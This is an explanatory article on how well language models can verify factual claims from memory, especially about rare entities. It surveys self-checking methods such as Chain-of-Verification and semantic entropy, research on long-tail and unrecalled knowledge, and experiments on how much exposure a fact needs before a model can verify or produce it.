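# How well language models can check claims about rare entities and facts they never learned

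## How a language model checks a claim from memory

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. Some of its answers to factual questions are false, and one simple remedy is to have the model check its own answers. A *closed-book check* does this using only the model's weights and the text of the prompt, with no search engine or documents. It can draw only on what the model learned in training, so it is most doubtful for obscure people and places, recent events, and facts that the training data never contained.

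### Why a model can answer without a stored fact

The weights are the billions of numbers that determine a model's predictions. In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, an algorithm runs through a huge body of text and adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them one by one. For example, thousands of pages mention the capital of France, so the model learns to give "Paris" a high probability when asked what the capital is. Researchers call the knowledge a model gains this way its *parametric knowledge*.

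A language model always returns a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one, so it produces an answer even where a database with no entry would return nothing. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives two unfinished sentences as examples. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probabilities may be nearly flat, since many John Smiths have had many jobs. The software still picks a word, and the finished sentence reads as smoothly as the one about Messi.

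Pretraining gives little protection against this, because the text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the problem to sorting pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to read a pet's birthday off a picture, because birthdays follow no pattern. Spelling has patterns a model can learn, while one-off facts are like the birthdays. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

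The later journal version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ties this kind of error to checking. Take a collection of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them by whether the model gives each one a probability above a fixed threshold. The theorem then says:

error rate in generated answers ≥ 2 × (share of statements missorted) − |V|/|E| − δ

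|V| is the number of valid responses and |E| is the number of possible errors. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 possible errors, so the fraction is about 0.005. δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pretraining tends to make small. If the probabilities cannot separate true birthdays from false ones at all, the missorted share approaches one half and the error rate approaches 100%. The theorem covers models that have only been pretrained, and later training can teach a model to decline to answer. It also concerns the model's probabilities, which may not match its answer when asked directly whether a claim is true. Still, it gives a reason to expect that a model that has no basis for answering a question will also be unable to check a proposed answer from memory.

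### Chain-of-Verification

A language model may be able to check its own claims because recognising a fact can be easier than producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) contrast generating an answer to "What is the capital of France?" with verifying one, as in "Is Paris the capital of France?" A verifier can mistakenly reject a true claim or accept a false one.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known closed-book procedure, Chain-of-Verification. One model performs all four steps, using different prompts. The paper's example starts with a request for politicians born in New York.

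1. **Draft.** The model writes an answer as usual. Its list includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. **Plan.** Given the request and the draft, the model writes *verification questions*, each meant to test one claim: "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and the same for the other two.
3. **Answer.** The model answers the questions: Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, Boston for Bloomberg.
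4. **Revise.** Given the draft and the new answers, the model writes a corrected list, which keeps Trump and drops the other two.

The model produced the two false entries even though its weights also held the facts that showed they were wrong. Clinton represented New York in the Senate and Bloomberg was the city's mayor, so a request for New York politicians plausibly leads the model to list both, wherever they were born. A direct question about one person's birthplace avoids that association, and Dhuliawala and colleagues found that models answer such short questions more accurately than they compile lists.

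The third step works best when the prompt doesn't contain the draft. A language model conditions each word on all the text before it, so if the draft says Clinton was born in New York, the model is more likely to say so again, and a check that repeats the draft can't catch its errors. The simplest variant plans and answers the questions in a single prompt that also contains the draft. The "factored" variant puts each question in a separate prompt, without the draft or the other questions. Only the revision prompt includes the draft again, and it presents the new answers as coming "from another source".

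The wording of the questions matters too. ChatGPT correctly answered 29 July 1957 when asked when Fumio Kishida, the former Japanese prime minister, was born, but it said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. A yes/no question repeats the claim, and Dhuliawala and colleagues saw that the model tended to agree whether the claim was right or wrong, so open questions worked better for them.

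### Asking for a verdict, and asking several times

In a second kind of closed-book check, the model judges directly whether an answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question and a proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measure the probability it assigns to "(A)", which they call P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples made it more useful, and on short questions it improved further when the model was shown five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. A model has no explicit way to tell whether a proposed answer is its own, and its own wrong answers are hard to judge because it already generated them as plausible answers.

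The third kind of check asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses words, and measures whether the answers agree, without asking the model whether they are true. A stored fact should produce the same answer each time, while guesses should vary. In one version of SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues generate 20 extra passages and have a language model judge whether each one supports each sentence of the original passage. If 15 of the 20 don't support a sentence, it scores 0.75, where 1 means the sentence is probably invented.

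The comparison has to allow for different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers that imply each other and then compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The method catches errors that vary between attempts but misses false answers that the model repeats every time.

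### The same check on an obscure politician

Suppose the subject is an invented figure, Ilse Prothero, instead of Clinton. She served one term on the council of a small Welsh harbour town. The training data contains her name once, in a list of councillors, and never mentions her birthplace. A user asks for a short biography, and the draft says she was born in Swansea.

Planning is as easy as before. The model can write "Where was Ilse Prothero born?" without any information about her, because the question needs only the sentence it is testing. The problem arises at the third step, which requires her birthplace. The model's weights don't contain that, only rough information about where Welsh councillors tend to come from.

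If the answer is Swansea again, it matches the draft, and a guess now looks like a confirmed fact. If the answer is Cardiff, the check has correctly exposed a conflict, but the model has no basis for choosing between the towns, and the revision may just replace one guess with another. Only "I don't know" is a good reason to delete the claim in the last step. Hiding the draft prevents copying, but the model still doesn't know the town, and two guesses from the same weights will often favor the same answer. The question is also a *presupposing question*, one that assumes Prothero exists. If the model had invented her as well as her birthplace, asking where she was born would not reveal that.

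The other checks are also limited by the missing fact, but in different ways. When asked whether a Welsh councillor was "born in Swansea", the model can only judge how plausible Swansea is as a birthplace for a Welsh councillor. Repeated sampling works better if the answers vary between Swansea, Cardiff and Bangor, because the disagreement is a warning even when the model doesn't know the right town. But it doesn't show which town is right, or whether any of them is.

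*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a test of Chain-of-Verification, without tools, on questions about the properties of materials. Among the answers the model committed to, the error rate fell from 21.7% to 18.8% on a molecular task and rose from 5.8% to 6.0% on a crystalline one. The paper explains that the model cannot supply a reference value it lacks. This is the same problem at the third step as in the birthplace example, but with a measured quantity.

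### Is the claim true, and does the model know enough to say?

The Prothero case shows the difference between two questions that are easy to confuse when checking a claim. The first is whether the claim is true, and the second is whether the model knows enough to say. Kadavath and colleagues describe the first as a question about the world and the second as a question about the model.

Either question can have a good answer while the other does not. Suppose Prothero was born in Swansea. A model that knows nothing about her and calls the claim true is correct by luck, while one that declines to judge has accurately indicated that it doesn't know. A model can also reject the claim that she was born on the Moon without knowing anything about her. Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about test design, noting that a model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France more readily than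 "London". A benchmark full of absurd falsehoods will therefore make a model look better informed than it is.

Kadavath and colleagues tested the second question directly by training a model to output P(IK), the probability that "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each training question, graded them, and trained an extra output to predict how likely the model was to be right without seeing a proposed answer. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 (the answer is Idaho), P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, which gave the model more information for answering the same question.

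### Measuring a check

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model gives ten answers with 70% confidence each and seven are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only four are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

*Discrimination* is the ability to score right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is *ROC-AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

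A model can be well calibrated without being able to separate right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. If it states 60% confidence in every answer and 60% are right, its calibration is perfect but its ROC-AUC is 0.5. If it states 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one, its ROC-AUC is 1, but it is far too confident in the wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average ROC-AUC of 0.790 across 30 pairings of task and model, compared with 0.698 for P(True). The models they tested dated from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

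A model can score well at checking its own answers without being able to tell right ones from wrong ones. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The largest model judged its own multiple-choice answers correctly 80% to 84% of the time on material from its training data, and 53% to 55% of the time on later events. The drop suggests that self-checking depends on stored facts. But 80% to 83% of the model's answers on the trained material were right, so approving every answer would have scored about as well there.

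*Abstention* means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI gives these figures for two of its 2025 models:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

When only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini. When each wrong answer also loses a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. Kalai and colleagues tried a small sampling check on newer models, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of the total, but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%.

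Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. A model needs calibrated confidence to apply this rule, but it benefits only if it can also discriminate between answers that are more and less likely to be right. A model that states 60% confidence in everything would answer every question at t = 0.5 and none at t = 0.75.

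## What it means for a model not to know a fact

A model that never learned Ilse Prothero's birthplace can't check a claim about it from memory. A model may also get the birthplace wrong because it fails to recall a fact it stored, because it stored the fact so weakly that the right answer appears only occasionally, or because it learned something false. The user sees a wrong answer in every case, but each cause needs a different remedy.

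### Four ways to lack a fact

It is easiest to be sure that a fact is missing from a model's training data when researchers have removed it themselves. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) picked a set of trivia questions, deleted from a training set every document they could find that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained a new model on the rest. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they would delete every document they found that names both Dante and Florence. A model trained this way can still guess an Italian city, but its training data contains almost no text from which to learn the right one.

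A model can also have a fact in its weights and fail to produce it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine of the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. In 1,000 attempts it never wrote "Volvo Buses", the answer in the researchers' key, though it sometimes wrote "Volvo", which they also accepted. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity still scored "Volvo Buses" above all the other answers, so the weights apparently held some information about who makes the bus.

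A model may also store a fact only weakly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 about the occupation of Scott McGrew, who is a journalist. Its most probable answers included "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appeared only among answers sampled with some randomness. The weights may hold a faint trace of the fact, or the model may have guessed, since there are only so many common occupations. An occasional right answer isn't enough to tell which.

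A model can learn a fact wrongly. If the only page that gave Prothero's birthplace had misprinted Swansea as Swindon, a model could learn the error perfectly. The nearest published example is in *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), where GPT-4 was asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. Stuart Woods wrote it, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who published a better-known novel with the same title five years later. GPT-4 may have attached the wrong author to Woods's book, or it may never have learned of that book and have answered about Palahniuk's. One would need to see the training text to be certain.

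Rewording the question, or having the model reason before it answers, can help it recall a fact it missed the first time. Sampling the answer repeatedly tends to show when a fact is only weakly stored. None of these methods will supply a fact the model hasn't stored, and an error it has learned well is likely to persist through all of them.

### Known, weak and unknown facts

Researchers can't look a fact up in the weights, so they usually ask for it many times and count the right answers. Gekhman and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each question, each with four worked examples picked at random. From each prompt they took one *greedy* answer, which the model produces by choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. That gave 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, and the researchers sorted the facts into four groups:

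| Label | Rule | Share of facts | Right after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All greedy answers right | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers right, but not all | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer right, at least one sampled answer right | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | 1.8% |

The last column shows how the model did on the labelled questions after the researchers trained it further on other questions of the same kind. The model answered nearly all of the HighlyKnown questions and almost none of the Unknown ones, so the labels did predict what it could do later. Other researchers have used the same four labels to sort facts in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

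"Unknown" here means only that the model never gave the expected answer. For example, one Unknown question is "Where is Benedict located?", and the expected answer is "Hubbard County". The model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. Several places in the United States are called Benedict, so the ambiguous wording may explain these answers as much as a gap in the model's memory does.

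The labels also depend on an answer key, so a model cannot apply them to itself. Suppose a model is asked eight times where Prothero was born and answers Cardiff every time. The fact is known if she was born in Cardiff and unknown if she was born in Swansea, but the eight answers are the same either way. Without the key, a model can measure how well its answers agree, as SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy do, but it can't count how many are right.

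### A map of 791,060 facts

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, applied a simplified version of these labels on a much larger scale. They took 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, mostly about Arab culture. A language model separate from those tested wrote one Arabic and one English question for each fact, and the researchers stored the sentence from the article that supports the answer. They then asked all the questions to five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B.

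Each model answered each question eight times. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were right, as weak if at least 25% were, and as unknown otherwise. If all eight answers were valid, a known fact had six or more right answers, a weak fact had two to five, and an unknown fact had one or none. This is stricter than the 2024 scheme, in which a single right answer keeps a fact out of the unknown group.

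The share of unknown facts ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Even among the tenth of facts with the most-viewed subjects, at least 58% were unknown for every model. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because the automatic grader rejected some answers that a second, more flexible grader accepted. The estimated grading error ranged from 4.6% to 13.4%, which is too small to change the overall result.

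The models also tended to lack the same facts. The researchers measured this with the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of facts in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one of them. For pairs of models from different developers, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones.

Much of that contrast follows from the sizes of the sets, though. If two models each failed on 90% of the facts and their failures were independent, both would fail on 81% of the facts and at least one would fail on 99%, so the overlap of their unknown sets would be 0.82 by chance alone. The overlap of their known sets would be only 0.05. Aijaz and colleagues found that, for their own models, the unknown overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times what chance would give, while the known overlap was 5 to 12 times. Relative to chance, then, the models overlap more in the facts they know than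 in the facts they don't.

When one model didn't know a fact, a model from another developer didn't know it either in 76% to 99% of cases, which is 4 to 22 percentage points more often than expected from the second model's overall failure rate. A second model trained on similar text will usually have no better basis than the first for checking a claim about such a fact.

The "known" and "unknown" labels are more reliable than the "weak" label. When the researchers drew eight new answers from Gemma-4-12B for each of about 5,000 facts, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the weak ones did. A fact labelled weak may easily be labelled known or unknown in the next run.

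### Rare facts in earlier models

Earlier research had linked models' ignorance to rarity. A person, place, work or event that rarely appears in training text is called a *long-tail entity*. The name comes from the long, thin end of a graph that ranks things by how often they appear. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 tested models on such entities, each using its own proxy for rarity.

For each of a set of trivia questions, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters and public training data, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts are rough, since only 33% of a sample of 300 documents that the researchers read themselves contained enough information to answer the question.

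Two results suggest that this correlation doesn't arise because questions about rare things are harder in some other way. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. And the model retrained without the relevant documents did much worse on questions that had originally had many of them, but about as poorly as before on questions that had only ever had a few.

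PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), instead measures a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. Some of the right answers on rare subjects were probably guesses, since a person's name often suggests their nationality, and accuracy on questions about countries was high whether or not the subject was popular.

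Sun and colleagues ranked entities by popularity and divided the list into a head, a torso and a tail, each accounting for a third of the total popularity. Because popularity is uneven, more than 99.9% of film titles fell in the tail. GPT-4, which was allowed to answer "unsure" and often did, correctly answered 40.3% of the questions about head entities, 33.4% of those about torso entities and 19.0% of those about tail entities.

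All of these models are now old, and some of the conclusions drawn from them are out of date. Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend line and estimated that matching people on rare questions would take more than 10^18 parameters, millions of times more than BLOOM had. That projection was for one family of models trained on one collection of text. Newer models have made progress on rare facts, but not everywhere. In the test by Aijaz and colleagues, going from 12 to 31 billion parameters raised the share of facts that Gemma 4 knew from 6.5% to 12.9% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 17.0% in English, but at least 80% remained unknown in both languages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), also describes failures on infrequent knowledge as persistent even though average performance has improved.

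### Missing knowledge or failed recall?

The early studies took a model's wrong answers about rare facts mainly as a sign that it had not learned them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that this is mostly no longer true of the strongest models. The empty shelf in the title stands for a fact the model never stored, and the lost key for one it stored but can't retrieve.

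The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson co-founded the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model has stored, or *encoded*, a fact, the researchers show it the article's text up to just before the answer and ask it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the next detail. The model must respond without reasoning first. If it gets more than half of the graded answers right on either task, the fact counts as encoded.

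A separate test checks whether the model *knows* the fact. The model answers four ordinary questions without the article. Two follow the article's direction (who was the bassist?) and two reverse it (which band did Paterson help to form?). To pass, the model must answer each question correctly more than half the time.

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. GPT-5 could recall most of the facts, 62% straight away and another 22% when it could reason before answering. It had encoded a further 12% but couldn't recall them even with reasoning, and it neither encoded nor recalled the other 4%. So about three quarters of the facts it couldn't recall with reasoning were ones it had encoded.

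Rare facts fit the same pattern. When facts were ranked by how often their pages are viewed, GPT-5 had encoded 91% of the bottom fifth and 98% of the top fifth. But without reasoning, it could recall only 53% of the encoded facts in the bottom fifth, compared with 78% in the top fifth. This suggests that rarity now affects recall more than storage, at least in the strongest models and for facts of this kind.

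GPT-5 succeeded on reversed questions for 91% of the encoded facts when it chose from four options, but for only 74% when it had to produce the answer itself. Guessing accounts for some of that gap. But questions in the article's direction had the same chance of a lucky guess, and for those the multiple-choice format raised GPT-5's success rate only from 83% to 86%. So showing the model a claim to check may sometimes succeed where an open question fails, even though open questions worked better for Dhuliawala and colleagues.

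The word "encoded" can mislead because the article's text may help a model guess the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts and the smallest model encoded only about 14% of the facts tested. The definitions also widen the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions in both directions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed all four for about 65% of its encoded facts. In the article's direction alone, it passed for 83%, and for 95% with reasoning. Much of what WikiProfile counts as failed recall is therefore trouble with reversed questions.

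Aijaz and colleagues instead interpret their results as missing knowledge. They note that for 91% to 98% of the unknown facts, none of the eight attempts gave the right answer, and that a classifier could tell many unknown facts from known ones by the model's internal state before it answered. Neither observation rules out failed recall. A fact is labeled unknown because right answers are absent or nearly so, so the first figure largely follows from the definition. The internal state might equally signal that the model is about to fail to recall something it has stored. The researchers partly concede this when they write that the gap is real "for any practical purpose", whether the cause is storage or extraction.

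A model can also fail all eight attempts at a fact it sometimes gets right. If it gives the right answer in one attempt out of 20 on average, it will fail all eight 66% of the time. Because the unknown label allows one right answer, the fact will get that label 94% of the time.

*Inside-Out* tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. They then added the true answer to the list and had their classifier score all the candidates. For 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it.

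Those 9% are about one in six of the questions that the models never answered correctly. So a thousand failed attempts, let alone eight, don't prove that a model lacks a fact. For the other five in six, there was no such sign that the models had stored the answer. One in six may also be too high, since the classifier could sometimes rank the true answer first by luck, particularly when the model had produced few different wrong answers.

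Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, report much more hidden knowledge. In their example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but assigns a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. On questions drawn from Wikipedia data, Llama-3-8B's most probable token matched the right answer in 17.2% of cases, and one of its top five tokens did in 57.9%. But they counted a match whenever a token shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so many wrong words would count. Blocking the response "unsure" raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy on popular entities from 11.2% to 23.0%, which is better evidence of hidden knowledge.

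Before choosing between the two readings, it helps to see how little the main studies have in common:

| | Calderon and colleagues | Aijaz and colleagues | *Inside-Out* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2,150 from the openings of Wikipedia articles | 791,060 from Arabic Wikipedia | About 1,700 of four kinds |
| Models | 13, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Five open models, 8 to 120 billion parameters | Three open models, 7 to 9 billion parameters |
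| Attempts per question | 8 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Sign that a fact is stored | Right answer when shown the article's text | Right answers to the bare question | Classifier ranks the true answer first |

The choice of facts probably explains much of the disagreement. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have stored, so that they could measure storage even in small models. Their figure of 95% to 98% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have stored nearly everything in Wikipedia. Gemma 3 27B encoded 76% of the WikiProfile facts and knew 37% of them without reasoning. The newer and slightly larger Gemma 4 31B knew only 17% of the Arabic Wikipedia facts when asked in English, even though that test required a correct answer to only one question per fact and included no reversed questions.

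The open models probably never stored most of the Arabic Wikipedia facts they fail to recall. If they had, reasoning should have helped them recall many of these facts, as it did for GPT-5. But with reasoning, the share of Arabic facts that Gemma-4-12B knew rose only from 6.5% to 9.0%. The models probably do store some of the facts they fail to recall. *Inside-Out* suggests that these are a minority, but its figure of one in six comes from different facts and older models and may not apply here.

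A direct test would be to show the open models the Arabic Wikipedia text up to the answer, as Calderon and colleagues did with their articles, and count how many of the unknown facts they complete. Aijaz and colleagues already have the supporting sentence for every fact. Even a good result would be of limited use for closed-book checking, because someone checking a claim from a model's memory doesn't normally have the text before the answer, and someone who had the article could check the claim there.

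## How much exposure a fact needs before a model can verify it

A model might recognise a true claim before it can produce the answer itself. Checking from memory could then catch errors even on facts the model fails to recall, such as those that Calderon and colleagues found models had stored but could not retrieve. This is hard to test with real facts because nobody can count how often each one appeared in a commercial model's training data. Davidson and colleagues instead taught models invented facts, so they could control the exposure from zero upwards.

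### Teaching models invented facts

The researchers had language models write 25 facts in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One of the facts is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each of the 150 facts came with ten training sentences that stated it in different words. They trained eight open models on these sentences, a smaller version (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger version (11 to 14 billion) of each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

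After every *epoch*, or full pass through the sentences, each model took three kinds of test, none of which appeared in its training:

- **Produce the answer:** what is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?
- **Accept a true claim:** is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?
- **Reject a false claim:** is Hoibalbali the cure for malaria?

The researchers phrased each verification question in two ways, asking once whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so a tendency to agree gives a model no advantage.

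### Scoring a verifier

A model that says yes to everything accepts every true claim, so a useful score has to count false claims as well and allow for how common they are. If α is the share of claims that are false, Davidson and colleagues' corrected score is:

verification score = (1 − α) × (share of true claims accepted) + α × (share of false claims rejected) − max(α, 1 − α)

The first term is the overall share of correct verdicts. The second, which is subtracted from it, is the share a model would get right by always giving the more likely verdict.

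For example, GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of true claims and rejected 88% of false ones about the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. If half the claims are false, 84% of its verdicts are right, compared with 50% for always giving the same verdict, so it scores 0.34. If only 10% are false, 80.8% of its verdicts are right, but accepting every claim would be right 90% of the time, so it scores −0.09. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, but when false claims are that rare, someone who took all its verdicts at face value would do better to ignore them and accept every claim.

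A model that knows nothing relevant accepts true and false claims equally often, so its score can't rise above zero, however often it accepts claims. For example, if it accepts 60% of each, it scores 0 when half the claims are false and −0.32 when 10% are.

### Verification comes earlier and lasts longer

All eight models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. For part of the training, verification accuracy was well above chance while production accuracy was still near zero. By the end of training, the gap had closed in every model except the smaller Phi-4.

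However, the false claims made this test fairly easy. The researchers wanted claims that were clearly false, so they paired invented names with real ones, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. A model could therefore pass by accepting any claim that contained only invented names it had seen in training, without learning which drug went with which disease. Pairing Hoibalbali with a different invented disease would have ruled that out.

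The *training loss*, which measures how poorly a model predicts its training text, did not show when either ability appeared. It could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found a similar problem when they trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model trained with coarse 4-bit arithmetic had only about 2% higher loss on unseen web text than one trained with the usual 16 bits, but it needed 1.52 times as many exposures to recall the same facts. Loss is an average over all the text, and rare facts make up very little of it.

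Davidson and colleagues then trained their models further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point, especially in larger models and after longer training on the original facts. (When they instead replaced a fact with a new version, the models often accepted both.)

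In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar split after training Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. Its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on most multiple-choice tests barely changed. Much of that drop came from how the model phrased its answers rather than from forgetting. Of 300 newly failed answers, 77% were too wordy or in the wrong format, and adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of them. Wordiness is less likely to explain the collapse in Davidson and colleagues' models, because their grader accepted any answer that contained the right name.

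A model can verify a fact before it can answer open questions about it only if it has already learned to judge statements as true or false. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested OLMo 3 7B on 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, at different points in its training. By step 85,000, the model could answer open questions about at least a quarter of them. It reached that level at marking statements true or false more than a million steps later, in a late stage of training. Davidson and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions, so their models could judge statements before they were exposed to the invented facts.

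Elhelo and colleagues still found signs that recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. When the model could produce a fact in one format, it could often produce it in others as soon as it had learned those formats. This transfer was much less common when the model could only pick the fact out in a multiple-choice test.

### Three levels of exposure

Davidson and colleagues explain their results with two thresholds of exposure. A model can neither verify nor produce a fact below the lower threshold. It can verify but not produce a fact between the two, and it can do both with a fact above the higher one. Ilse Prothero's birthplace is below both thresholds.

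Their experiment doesn't show how many mentions on the web it takes to cross either threshold, because the models were trained on ten clean statements of each fact in every epoch, while mentions on the web are scattered among billions of pages. Two pretraining experiments give rough counts for producing an answer. In Lu and Zhang's mix of biographies and web text, a model with about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose mostly between 10 and 100 exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used models with 360 million parameters and found that accuracy on invented facts climbed steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off around 1,000. These models are tiny by current standards, and neither experiment measured how much less exposure verification would need.

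Larger models probably need less exposure to a fact before they can produce it as an answer. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. As models got larger and topics better covered, quality stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. Model size and topic coverage together explained 60% of the variation. According to *LMEnt* (2025), frequency alone doesn't determine whether a model learns a fact, and when the fact first appears in training may also matter. It is therefore better to treat the exposure thresholds as ranges than as fixed counts.

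### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by comparing three subjects that the web covers to very different degrees: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, final scores of NBA basketball games, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. For each year from 2002 to 2024, they sampled 100 prices, 50 games and 40 draws. They asked each model to produce the figure, to judge whether the true figure was correct, and to do the same for an altered figure. To make the altered figures, they changed prices by up to 2%, shifted scores by 1 to 10 points, and replaced two of the five main lottery numbers.

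The results followed the expected order. Models tended to do poorly on older events, then to verify better than they produced, and to do both well on recent ones. They reached that last stage earliest for share prices and later for basketball, and never fully reached it for the lottery. The table gives averages over all three subjects and all years, with the corrected score for the case where half the claims are false:

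| Model | Produced the right answer | Accepted true claims | Rejected false claims | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 0.17 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 0.23 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 0.13 |
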